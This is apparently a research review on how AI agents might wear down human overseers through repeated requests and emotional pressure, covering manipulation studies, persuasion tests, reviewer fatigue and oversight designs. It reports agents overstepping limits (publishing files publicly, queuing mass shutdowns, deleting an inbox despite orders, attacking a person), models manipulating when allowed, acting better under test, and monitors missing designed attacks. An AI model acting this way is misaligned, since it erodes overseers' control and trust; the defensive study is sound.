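How much a model manipulates compared with other models seems to depend on the setting, which suggests that manipulativeness is not a fixed trait of particular models. Zaman and colleagues ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in simulated settings such as bargaining, sales and committee work, and ranked them by how often they manipulated in each of five settings. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 would mean no relation.

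Six models are too few for a precise estimate. Even if two rankings of six models were unrelated, their correlation would typically be about 0.45 away from zero by chance, so a moderate general tendency could have gone unnoticed. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared fifteen models on nine tests of persuasion and manipulation, and found an average correlation of 0.25 among the eight reliable tests. Part of the disagreement arose because some models refused certain tasks, mostly those involving manipulation.

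Both studies are evidence against a model having one general drive to manipulate people, but they are weaker evidence on whether it would do so in a setting that rewards it. In one of Zaman and colleagues' games, players could contribute tokens to a common pool or keep them. Grok 4 kept none of its tokens when its instructions forbade manipulation and 96% when they permitted it. An agent's good behaviour in one job is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour in another. The manipulation in this study also consisted mainly of distorting or withholding information, so the study doesn't show whether models would repeat requests until someone gave in.

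#### Persistence without a plan

An agent that keeps asking may just be trying to finish a hard task. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. The workaround was dangerous, but there is no reason to think the agent was trying to outlast anyone.

An agent that is only trying to finish its task should change its request when the overseer explains a refusal. It would look more like a strategy if the agent repeated the request with nothing new to add, and did so more often as the overseer's replies got shorter. But the fiftieth request is just as tiring in either case, so persistence is a danger to oversight even when the agent doesn't intend to wear the overseer down.

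### Whether automated review removes the problem

Software that reviews an agent's requests doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the planted commands than people did. If such checks replace human approval, premise 1 no longer applies to most requests.

Automated checks still make mistakes. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of these examples, down from 12%. The attacks were designed to get past the check, so it should miss a smaller share in ordinary work. But if an agent could make ten different attempts, each with an independent 7% chance of success, at least one would get through about 52% of the time.

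Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user sees far fewer requests, but those requests come from sessions where the agent has already been blocked repeatedly. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This leaves overseers with the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, and with less practice at making them, much as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

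### When a lapse could become a catastrophe

The evidence for premise 5 is strong for expensive harm but much weaker for catastrophe. At Anthropic, an agent in a long session tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check stopped it, preventing a serious loss for one company. A catastrophe would require an agent with far more power, or a decision such as releasing a dangerous model. No known study has measured how fatigue affects the people who make release or shutdown decisions.

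A mistaken approval is most likely to end in catastrophe when few people can stop the action, nobody can undo it, and the requester can try many times and control the pace.

The number of overseers matters a great deal if they make mistakes independently. Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a request. One reviewer who faces 50 requests will approve at least one about 64% of the time. If two reviewers must both approve, each request has only a 0.04% chance, and the chance of at least one success in 50 falls to

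$$1 - (1 - 0.02^2)^{50} \approx 0.02$$

Now suppose the same flood of requests tires both reviewers, so that each approves bad requests 20% of the time. The chance of at least one joint approval becomes

$$1 - (1 - 0.2^2)^{50} \approx 0.87$$

A second reviewer adds little protection if whatever tires the first also tires the second. A flood of requests has much less effect on reviewers who can set their own pace, for example by leaving the requests until morning.

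Most overseers today face only some of these conditions. A programmer works at a pace the agent sets, but can usually repair the damage from a bad approval. Executives deciding whether to release a model may find the decision hard to reverse, but they normally make it once and can take their time.

All four conditions could hold for an operator working alone at night, supervising many agents with access to critical infrastructure. Even if no system were scheming, a fault could produce hundreds of urgent, genuine requests, and the operator might wrongly approve one because it looked like all the others.

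## Testing for pressure that does not work through arguments

Developers test models for manipulation before releasing them. Most of these tests measure how well a model changes someone's mind in a short conversation, so a model could pass them all and still wear down a reviewer over a long shift.

### Counting manipulative cues

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model and had already published some of the results in its safety documents.

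The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should use live facial recognition. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups:

- With explicit steering, participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics.
- With non-explicit steering, the model had the hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
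- The control group read information cards and never talked to the model.

The cards also favoured one side. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. At the end, the researchers explained that the charities, investment funds and food supplements were fictitious.

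The table shows how many people switched sides, among those who started out opposed to the side the model or the cards favoured.

| Domain | Information cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the model changed more minds than the cards did, but instructions to manipulate made no significant difference to how many people switched. In health, the instructions did make a difference. India's results differed from those of the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

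The researchers used a language model as a judge to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet it was hardly more persuasive with the instructions. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded in those that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade.

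The judge also made mistakes. It matched experts' labels on 95% of clear examples but ordinary annotators' labels on only 57% of a harder set.

Another experiment, in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. In it, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some conversations the chatbot secretly pursued another aim. The conversations' scores on four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved.

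#### What the eight cues leave out

| Cue | What the judge looked for |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a danger or inventing one |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted badly, or would by doing nothing |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to come |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing a deadline or a shortage |
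| Social conformity pressure | Pushing someone to fit in with a person, a group or society |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermining trust in other people, the news or institutions |
| Doubt in one's perception | Making someone question their memory, abilities or point of view |
| Othering and maligning | Blaming or disparaging an out-group |

Some of these cues add false claims to the evidence, while guilt mostly affects the person's condition. The judge looked for all of them in single replies, so none of them measures how many requests an agent sends, when it sends them, or whether it repeats the same request day after day. An agent that politely sent 300 accurate requests in one shift would score zero.

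The study measured repetition only indirectly, through a survey question about whether the chatbot kept bringing up the same points. Agreement was highest in health, at about 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.2 in policy, and the model was also least successful in health. This is weak evidence that repetition fails, because people also found the model less knowledgeable in health, and the health cards were unusually persuasive.

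The study can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of people's condition either, because the arguments differed between groups. People in the finance experiment could ask the model questions, and they may have switched because they understood the funds better.

### Why the scores disagree

The nine automated tests in the comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues often gave different results for which of the fifteen models were most persuasive. Seven models came first on at least one test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

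Scores on tests of rational persuasion, such as writing a convincing case for one side of a debate, correlated fairly well with each other, at 0.56 on average. The average correlation among the three reliable tests of manipulation was 0.03. With so few tests, this difference could be due to chance, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of groupings they had tried.

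Refusals help to explain it. Models rarely refuse to argue honestly for something, so those tests mostly measure ability, which tends to rise with a model's general capability. Some of the most capable models refuse to manipulate, and the tests score a refusal as a failure. Roughly,

$$\text{score} = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

In one test, a model must try to convince someone of a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused, but in 64% of its answers it corrected the claim instead of defending it. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its overall success rate would be about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). A model that tried 88% of the time and succeeded at the median rate would get 55%, although it is worse at deceiving people when it tries.

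Leaving out open refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation across the eight reliable tests from 0.25 to 0.34, so refusals explain only part of the low correlation. This step misses quiet refusals like GPT-5.6 Sol's. When the researchers removed those from the false-claim test, its average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

A model can therefore score low on manipulation because it is unwilling to manipulate, even if it is able to. Its willingness may change with its instructions, as Grok 4's did in the token game.

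These tests are also too short to detect attrition. In one, the model tries to persuade a reluctant simulated person to agree to a harmless request. The conversation ends after four refusals or ten turns, so the test cannot show what would happen at the fiftieth request.

### Keeping the arguments fixed

A test for state-based influence should give everyone the same evidence $E$ and vary only their condition. The quantity to measure is

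$$\Delta = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{worn down}, E) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{rested}, E)$$

The request needs to contain a fault that the researchers planted, so that they know approving it is a mistake. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is a good model for this part. Its figures would make $\Delta$ about 12 percentage points if the early and late groups differed only in how worn down they were. A better version would randomize the command's position. It would also calculate $\Delta$ for harmless commands, to separate a change in criterion from a loss of sensitivity.

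Keeping $E$ fixed is harder than it sounds. Someone who has just approved 100 harmless requests is more tired than a newcomer, but also has more evidence that the agent is reliable. Three randomly assigned groups could deal with this:

| Group | Before the planted fault |
|---|---|
| Tired | Reviews 100 routine requests, then continues without a break |
| Rested | Reviews the same 100 requests, then sleeps for a night |
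| New | Reads an accurate record of the 100 requests |

Any difference between the tired and rested groups should come mostly from tiredness, because both have seen the same requests. A difference between the rested and new groups would suggest that reviewing the requests had formed a habit. These comparisons are imperfect, since people forget things overnight and may not take a written record as seriously as their own experience.

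A test of repetition would vary how many times reviewers had refused a request before the decision being measured. Every version would have to contain the same arguments, and the rested reviewers would need to be told how often the agent had already asked.

To test the effect of emotional tone, researchers would give everyone the same facts but add a plea, an insult or an accusation for only one group. They should check that both groups understood the facts equally well. They should also avoid pleas that convey information, such as "People will die," and use ones like "I thought you were kinder than this," which is mostly an attempt to cause guilt.

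Asking the same person to decide again after a rest keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison. But people may remember a fault they have already seen, so it is better to use two faults of similar difficulty and randomly choose which one each person sees while tired. Half the people should also start with the rested session, because otherwise the effect of practice could look like the effect of rest.

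#### How many people it takes

Suppose rested reviewers catch 17% of planted faults and worn-down reviewers catch 5%, as in Anthropic's early and late groups. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If each person sees one fault, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

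where $p_1 = 0.17$, $p_2 = 0.05$ and $\bar{p} = 0.11$ is their average. This gives

$$n \approx \frac{(0.867 + 0.366)^2}{0.12^2} \approx 105$$

A large AI company could easily afford a study with about 105 people in each group, so it is a little surprising that no known study has done this with random assignment. Detecting a smaller effect would take a much larger study. If the catch rate fell only from 17% to 12%, each group would need nearly 780 people.

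Planting several faults per person would save money. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so four faults are worth less than four separate people. With a correlation of 0.3 between a person's answers, they are worth about

$$\frac{4}{1 + 3 \times 0.3} \approx 2.1$$

people, and 50 in each group would be enough. But someone who catches one fault will probably look harder for the next. People also miss fewer faults when faults are common, so a test with too many of them would make reviewers look better than they are at work.

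#### Measuring the agent's contribution

A large $\Delta$ would show that reviewers can wear down, but not that a particular agent wears them down. To test an agent, researchers could record one of its sessions and replay it to two groups of reviewers. Suppose the agent sent 180 requests for a task that needed only 60. One group answers all 180, and the other answers the 60 necessary requests and gets a log of the rest. Both groups then see the same planted fault. If 94% of the first group and 86% of the second approve it, the unnecessary requests raised the approval rate by 8 percentage points.

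The same method could test timing, by replaying the requests at a steadier pace, or tone, by rewriting them in plain language. It would work whether the agent exerted the pressure by accident, because of its training, or on purpose. It also largely avoids refusals, because the agent is only doing its job and nobody asks it to manipulate anyone.

### Signs to watch for at work

Experiments can't cover every workplace, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring overseers for signs that their scrutiny is weakening. The table lists these signs, with a possible innocent explanation for each.

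| Sign | Possible warning | Innocent explanation | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Gets shorter, or doesn't increase for complicated requests | The reviewer has learned the job | Yes, but mostly as total waiting time |
| Override rate | Falls during a shift or over months | The agent has improved | Yes, with doctors and code reviewers |
| Requests for evidence | Don't increase when more is at stake | The agent already supplies the evidence | No known trial |
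| The agent's style | Becomes more confident or easier to skim as the user tires | The user asked for shorter answers | No known trial |
| Planted faults | The reviewer misses them | The fault was too obscure | Yes, with software testers and airport screeners |

Mitchell and colleagues present the signs based on requests for evidence and the agent's style as new proposals.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for several of the other signs in public software projects. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%. The share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11% to 6%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%.

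The approval rate for changes written by people in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

The median review time rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, whereas the expected warning sign was a fall. But Yu and colleagues measured the time between the submission of a change and its review, which is probably mostly waiting. Someone could ignore a change for a day and then approve it in ten seconds. Review time would be a useful warning sign only if it measured how long people spend reading.

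Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also reduced their comments the most. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers would also have approved more and commented less if the agents' code had improved. All four main agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality.

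They have a better argument that improvements to the agent don't fully explain the rise in approval. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the date, whereas updates to the agent should have affected experienced and new reviewers alike. Still, developers may have learned over time which tasks to give an agent, so the more experienced reviewers would also have seen better code. The data can't settle this because nobody planted a known fault in the code.

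#### Whether the agent changes as its user tires

An agent's style could easily match its user's tiredness by coincidence. People may leave simple tasks for the end of the day, and simple tasks need shorter explanations. An agent might also just copy its user's curt tone.

To test whether an agent exploits fatigue, researchers could write two versions of a user's messages with the same instructions, one alert and one showing signs of exhaustion, such as typing errors and a remark about the late hour. The agent would then do the same task with each. If it saved its riskiest request for the tired user, or explained that request less fully, this would be a serious warning. The user can be a script because the test measures how the agent responds to signs of tiredness, not whether a person gives in. The experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to recognise gullible users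 from cues in their messages, suggests that such a test could find an effect.

#### Monitoring the people who monitor

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people have a reason to improve it. A reviewer whose manager tracks reading time can leave the window open and do something else. If the manager wants more overrides, the reviewer can reject a few harmless requests. Planted faults are harder to game, as long as reviewers can't recognise them.

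### Obstacles

#### Exhausting people on purpose

Researchers have to protect the people they study, and a realistic test of exhaustion would harm some of them. Frenda and colleagues kept students awake for one night, which is probably near the limit of what an ethics committee would allow. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their experiments small because they did not think they could justify causing participants real harm.

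One way around this is to study people who will be tired anyway. Night-shift operators could agree in advance to receive some fake requests over the next few months, without knowing which ones are fake. Researchers would then randomly assign each fake request to arrive early or late in a shift. The fake requests would add almost nothing to anyone's workload and would have no effect if approved.

Emotional provocation is harder to study. Ethics committees are unlikely to allow an experiment that publicly attacks a volunteer's character, as an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh's. Researchers can use a mild reproach instead, but they might not learn much from it about how people respond to a severe attack.

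#### Simulated users

Testing with language models that play the part of users is cheap and doesn't tire human participants. Seven of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared use a simulated person. Repeating two of the tests with a different model in that role gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83, but both simulations could still differ from how people behave.

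*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with real ones, who reported their belief after each message from an AI persuader. About half of the real people barely changed their minds, while the rest moved a lot early on and then partly drifted back. Ordinary simulated users did not reproduce these patterns. A language model that judged how human the conversations seemed gave those with ordinary simulated users 65 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and 81 for a simulation that explicitly tracked its beliefs. The choice of simulation also changed which AI persuaders appeared best.

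Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. In the Google DeepMind study, when Gemini had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, it used manipulative cues in 22.3% of its replies to simulated users and 8.8% of its replies to real people. With instructions to manipulate, the figures were 64.5% and 30.3%.

None of this work simulated fatigue, which would probably be even harder to simulate. A language model doesn't get sleepy at the end of a shift. It may make more mistakes in a very long conversation, but there is no reason to expect them to match a tired person's. A programmer can make a simulated reviewer less accurate with every request, as in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, but then the rate of decline is an assumption. Such a simulation can help work out what would happen if people tired at a certain rate, but it can't show how fast they actually tire.

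#### Slow effects

Habits and attachment can take months to form, while most of these experiments were over within an hour. Yu and colleagues observed people at work for longer, but in such studies it is hard to tell whether a change in people's behavior comes from conditioning or from better code. A company could randomly assign staff to receive many or few approval requests for six months, then test everyone with the same planted faults. However, the most worn-down staff may leave before the end, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The company would probably also have replaced the agent by the time the results came out.

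#### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it, as Anthropic's newer models may have done in AISI's simulations. A test of pressure on overseers could have the same problem, especially if the scenario includes an obviously exhausted reviewer and a plainly dangerous action.

Replaying recorded sessions helps, because the agent did that work before anyone planned a test. The recordings have to come from real use, with the users' permission, and they may contain few risky requests. Replaying sessions also wouldn't catch an agent that pressures its overseer only when the stakes are unusually high.

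## Oversight designs that hold when the overseer is tired or upset

The measures in this section change the overseers' work, because telling overseers to be careful does little. Mackworth's observers missed as many signals when he urged them to pay special attention as when he didn't. Few researchers have tried these measures on people who oversee AI agents, and much of the evidence comes from hospitals, airports and laboratories.

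### Fewer and weightier decisions

The simplest protection against volume is to ask people less often. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, and a company can spare 100 minutes of a reviewer's time. In one design, the reviewer has to approve every action and has 20 seconds for each. In the other, an automated filter picks the 10 riskiest actions, the reviewer has 10 minutes for each, and the other 290 run without review. The numbers are invented, and the comparison rests on these assumptions:

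- Three of the 300 actions are harmful, and they are equally likely to come at any point in the day.
- The filter has a 90% chance of including each harmful action in its ten.
- The reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions during the first 20 prompts. The rate then falls by one percentage point per prompt until it reaches 10% at the 90th, and stays there.
- Having more time per prompt doesn't help the reviewer, and neither does seeing harmful actions more often.
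- Wrongly refusing a good action costs nothing.
- The agent doesn't learn how to get past the filter.

Over 300 prompts, the reviewer's average catch rate is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.80 + 70 \times 0.445 + 210 \times 0.10}{300} \approx 0.23$$

where 0.445 is the average over the 70 prompts during which the rate is falling.

| Per day | 300 prompts | 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the reviewer sees | 3 | 2.7 |
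| Harmful actions the reviewer stops | 0.68 | 2.16 |
| Harmful actions that go through | 2.32 | 0.84 |
| Share of prompts that are harmful | 1% | 27% |

The design with ten prompts lets through just over a third as many harmful actions. It would do better even if the filter found only 30% of them. The fourth assumption probably understates its advantage, since people miss fewer faults when faults are common. But if the reviewer never tired, checking everything would be slightly better, stopping 2.4 harmful actions.

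The result is much less encouraging if reviewers do as badly as Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards. The reviewer would then stop 7% of harmful actions with 300 prompts and 15% with ten. Ten prompts are still better, but most harmful actions get through either way, so the company would do better to let the filter block actions itself.

How many prompts to cut depends on how good the filter is. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. It sent that many because the filter was poor at judging the deliberately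 difficult examples.

Showing people fewer permission prompts doesn't guarantee that they read the ones that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

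The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that was asked about every action. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in the rules group. Eighteen prompts are too few to exhaust anyone, so this doesn't test fatigue. The three designs also differed in several ways, so Yan can't tell which difference mattered.

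#### Reviewing actions in groups

Reviewers can also judge a group of actions together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, an agent might open a customer list, compress it, and upload a file to a website. Each step looks routine, so a reviewer can recognize the data leak only by looking at the whole sequence.

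Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. This is safe only if the agent works on a copy, because otherwise any damage happens before the reviewer looks. The reviewer can also miss one bad change among fifty good ones.

Breast screening offers some evidence on working in batches. In England's programme, two readers examine each mammogram. Researchers had the second reader go through some batches in a different order, so that the two readers would tire on different scans. This made no difference to how many cancers they found, and detection did not decline with time on task (HealthManagement, 2016). Readers asked fewer women to come back for tests as a batch went on but found just as many cancers, so the researchers thought that batches of up to 60 were probably beneficial (CLAHRC WM).

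*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that mammogram readers' performance mostly improved during a batch. It suggests this is partly because a tumour stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants to look, whereas a radar signal disappears. If so, reviewers should do better with a queue they work through at their own pace than with prompts that interrupt them. But mammogram readers are experts who care about their patients, and may be more motivated than a programmer who wants to finish a task.

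### What automated checks miss

An automated check can read every request without tiring, and Anthropic's stopped 89% of the planted commands. In Yan's study, however, people who approved each action blocked about 6 percentage points more of the unrequested actions than the automated reviewer did. The study was small enough for this to be chance, but it is also plausible that people did better because they knew what they wanted. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous to anyone, but software may lack the information to tell whether a user wanted to send flowers to an aunt.

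A check that many people rely on also makes the same mistake for all of them, whereas individual reviewers make different mistakes. Fixing one weakness can create another. After Anthropic strengthened its check against simulated attacks, the check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

These are good reasons to reserve human review for decisions that depend on the user's wishes or could do great harm. But the reviewer still needs enough to do. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth warns that overload and boredom can affect the same overseer on the same day and call for almost opposite remedies. A reviewer with only ten prompts might get bored or lose the skill to judge them. Hallsworth suggests having overseers regularly practise the work that the AI has taken over.

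Overseers in workshops run by Faas and colleagues had a more positive experience when they used what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for errors, or concentrated on borderline cases. Either would be a better use of a person than approving whatever the filter sends.

### Rest and rotation

Shift limits seem an obvious protection against exhaustion, and hospitals have tested them in large trials. Medical residents, who are doctors in training in the United States, often worked 30-hour shifts. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* reports that in 2003 the organisation overseeing their training limited them to an average of 80 hours a week and to shifts of 24 hours, plus four hours to hand over patients.

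Some of the best evidence for limits on work hours comes from *Effect of reducing interns' work hours on serious medical errors* (2004). Interns, who are in their first year of training, made 36% more serious errors when their schedule included shifts of at least 24 hours than when it didn't. Observers watched the interns continuously, and the doctors who rated each incident didn't know which schedule the intern was on.

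Two larger trials found little benefit from strict rules. The FIRST trial, described in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2016), covered 117 surgery programmes and randomly exempted some of them from rules on maximum shift length and time off between shifts. Under the flexible rules, 9.1% of patients died or had serious complications, compared with 9.0% under the standard rules.

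The iCOMPARE trial made a similar comparison in 63 internal-medicine programmes. The share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the others. The difference between the two changes was within the margin the researchers had set in advance as acceptable.

Exhaustion may still be harmful. A patient's survival depends on many people besides the resident, and colleagues catch many mistakes. The flexible rules may also have had little effect on fatigue. According to Penn Medicine, iCOMPARE interns averaged about seven hours of sleep a day, and those with longer shifts slept no less.

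Shorter shifts have drawbacks too. In the surgical trial, 46% of residents under the standard rules reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 32% under the flexible rules. Residents under the standard rules were also nearly twice as likely to report leaving during an operation.

*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020) reports a trial in children's intensive care units. There were 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days when residents worked shifts of 16 hours or less, and 79 when they worked shifts of 24 hours or more. But residents on the shorter shifts also had more patients, 8.8 each on average compared with 6.7, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. The adjustment is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, and results varied widely between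 hospitals.

If a company shortens reviewers' shifts without hiring anyone, each reviewer may have to handle more requests per hour, which could cancel the benefit. The company should limit workload as well as hours. Hallsworth suggests a cap on how many AI systems one person supervises at once, and some time each day away from oversight. Handovers probably cause little disruption when each request makes sense by itself, but more when a reviewer takes over halfway through a long session and doesn't know what the agent has already done.

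There is no well-supported rule for how often reviewers should take breaks. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes much of the evidence on breaks as apparently contradictory, possibly because the studies covered different kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between tasks, including versions of the same task with and without AI. No known trial has tested this with people who oversee AI agents.

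### Making a refusal last

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after someone denies them permission. This is often useful, but it means one refusal may lead to several more requests.

Software outside the agent has to enforce an overseer's refusal, because the agent may not follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, and didn't stop when she told it to.

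That software could record each refusal and reject later requests for the same thing unless the agent offers new evidence. It should compare what the requests would do, because an agent can delete the same folder with many different commands. Deciding what counts as new evidence is difficult. An agent can nearly always add another argument, so it is safer to accept only changes that someone can check, such as a new backup or a new instruction from the user.

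A limit on resubmissions is cruder but easier to enforce. If a reviewer has a constant 2% chance of approving a bad request each time it is submitted, the request has about a 6% chance of being approved within three attempts, compared with 64% within fifty. The limit therefore helps even if the reviewer does not tire. Some good requests will also run out of attempts, so there should be a way to appeal to someone else.

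A company can rule out approval for the worst actions. Anthropic's automated check has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

People rarely choose firm rules for themselves. In Yan's study, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. A firm rule is hard to choose when "spend money" covers both a train ticket the user wants and a purchase they don't. Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. No known experiment has tested whether lasting refusals or resubmission limits keep overseers from being worn down.

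#### A second person

A colleague who hasn't heard the earlier requests will still have the patience that the first reviewer has lost. Suppose repeated requests have worn the first reviewer down to a 20% chance of approving a bad request, while the colleague's chance is 2%. If both must approve and they make mistakes independently, each request has a 0.4% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in fifty requests is

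$$1 - (1 - 0.2 \times 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.18$$

compared with 87% if both reviewers are worn down. With a limit of three requests, it is about 1%.

This works only if the agent needs both approvals, as Article 14 requires for biometric matches. If the colleague could overrule the refusal alone, the agent could get around it by asking another person. The colleague should know how many times the first reviewer refused and why, since those are facts about the request, but doesn't need to read every plea.

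A second person helps less when a fault is hard to notice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment in which two people searched the same images for rare targets. When one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

#### When nobody answers

If an agent can go ahead when nobody replies, it can get its way by asking while the reviewer is asleep, so it is safer to treat silence as refusal. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, major agent platforms have converged on having the agent pause before a consequential action and continue only after someone makes an explicit, recorded decision. Requiring more than a tap, as number matching does for login prompts, also prevents accidental approvals.

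The obvious drawback is that work stops overnight. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database. For such tasks, the company should decide beforehand what the agent must do if nobody answers, such as restore the old database.

### Planted faults and practice

Reviewers come to expect no problems after many uneventful approvals, and planted faults can counteract this. Airports have used this method for years in threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener soon learns whether they caught it. At many airports, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

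Screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of the added threats, but this may overstate how well they would find real ones, because screeners might learn to look for bad editing instead of weapons. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the system added a threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for bags.

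For AI agents, a planted fault could be a request to delete the wrong database, which the system would cancel if anyone approved it. The faults have to resemble real dangers, because *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets help people notice things that share features with them. A reviewer who practises on requests to delete databases may therefore get no better at spotting a leaked password. The benefit seemed to come less from the feedback than from making targets appear more common.

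Planting more targets makes people readier to report one, but doesn't always make them better at telling images that contain a target from those that don't. Chen and Howe compared planted targets with having two people check every image. In their simulated screening task, real targets appeared in 4% of images, and planted ones raised the total to 44%. People then took 23 seconds on average to decide that nothing was there, compared with 14 when two people checked each image. They seemed to find more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing improvement in their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

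Short bursts of practice with feedback are another option. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers scattered ten blocks of 40 extra images among these, half with a target, and told people after each extra image whether they had been right. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, though they raised more false alarms. Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of specialists who check cells for cervical cancer, also found better sensitivity.

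The effect wears off within a few dozen images, so a reviewer would need practice several times a day. This might suit someone who reviews requests full time, but a programmer trying to finish a task would probably find it maddening.

### Making people think first

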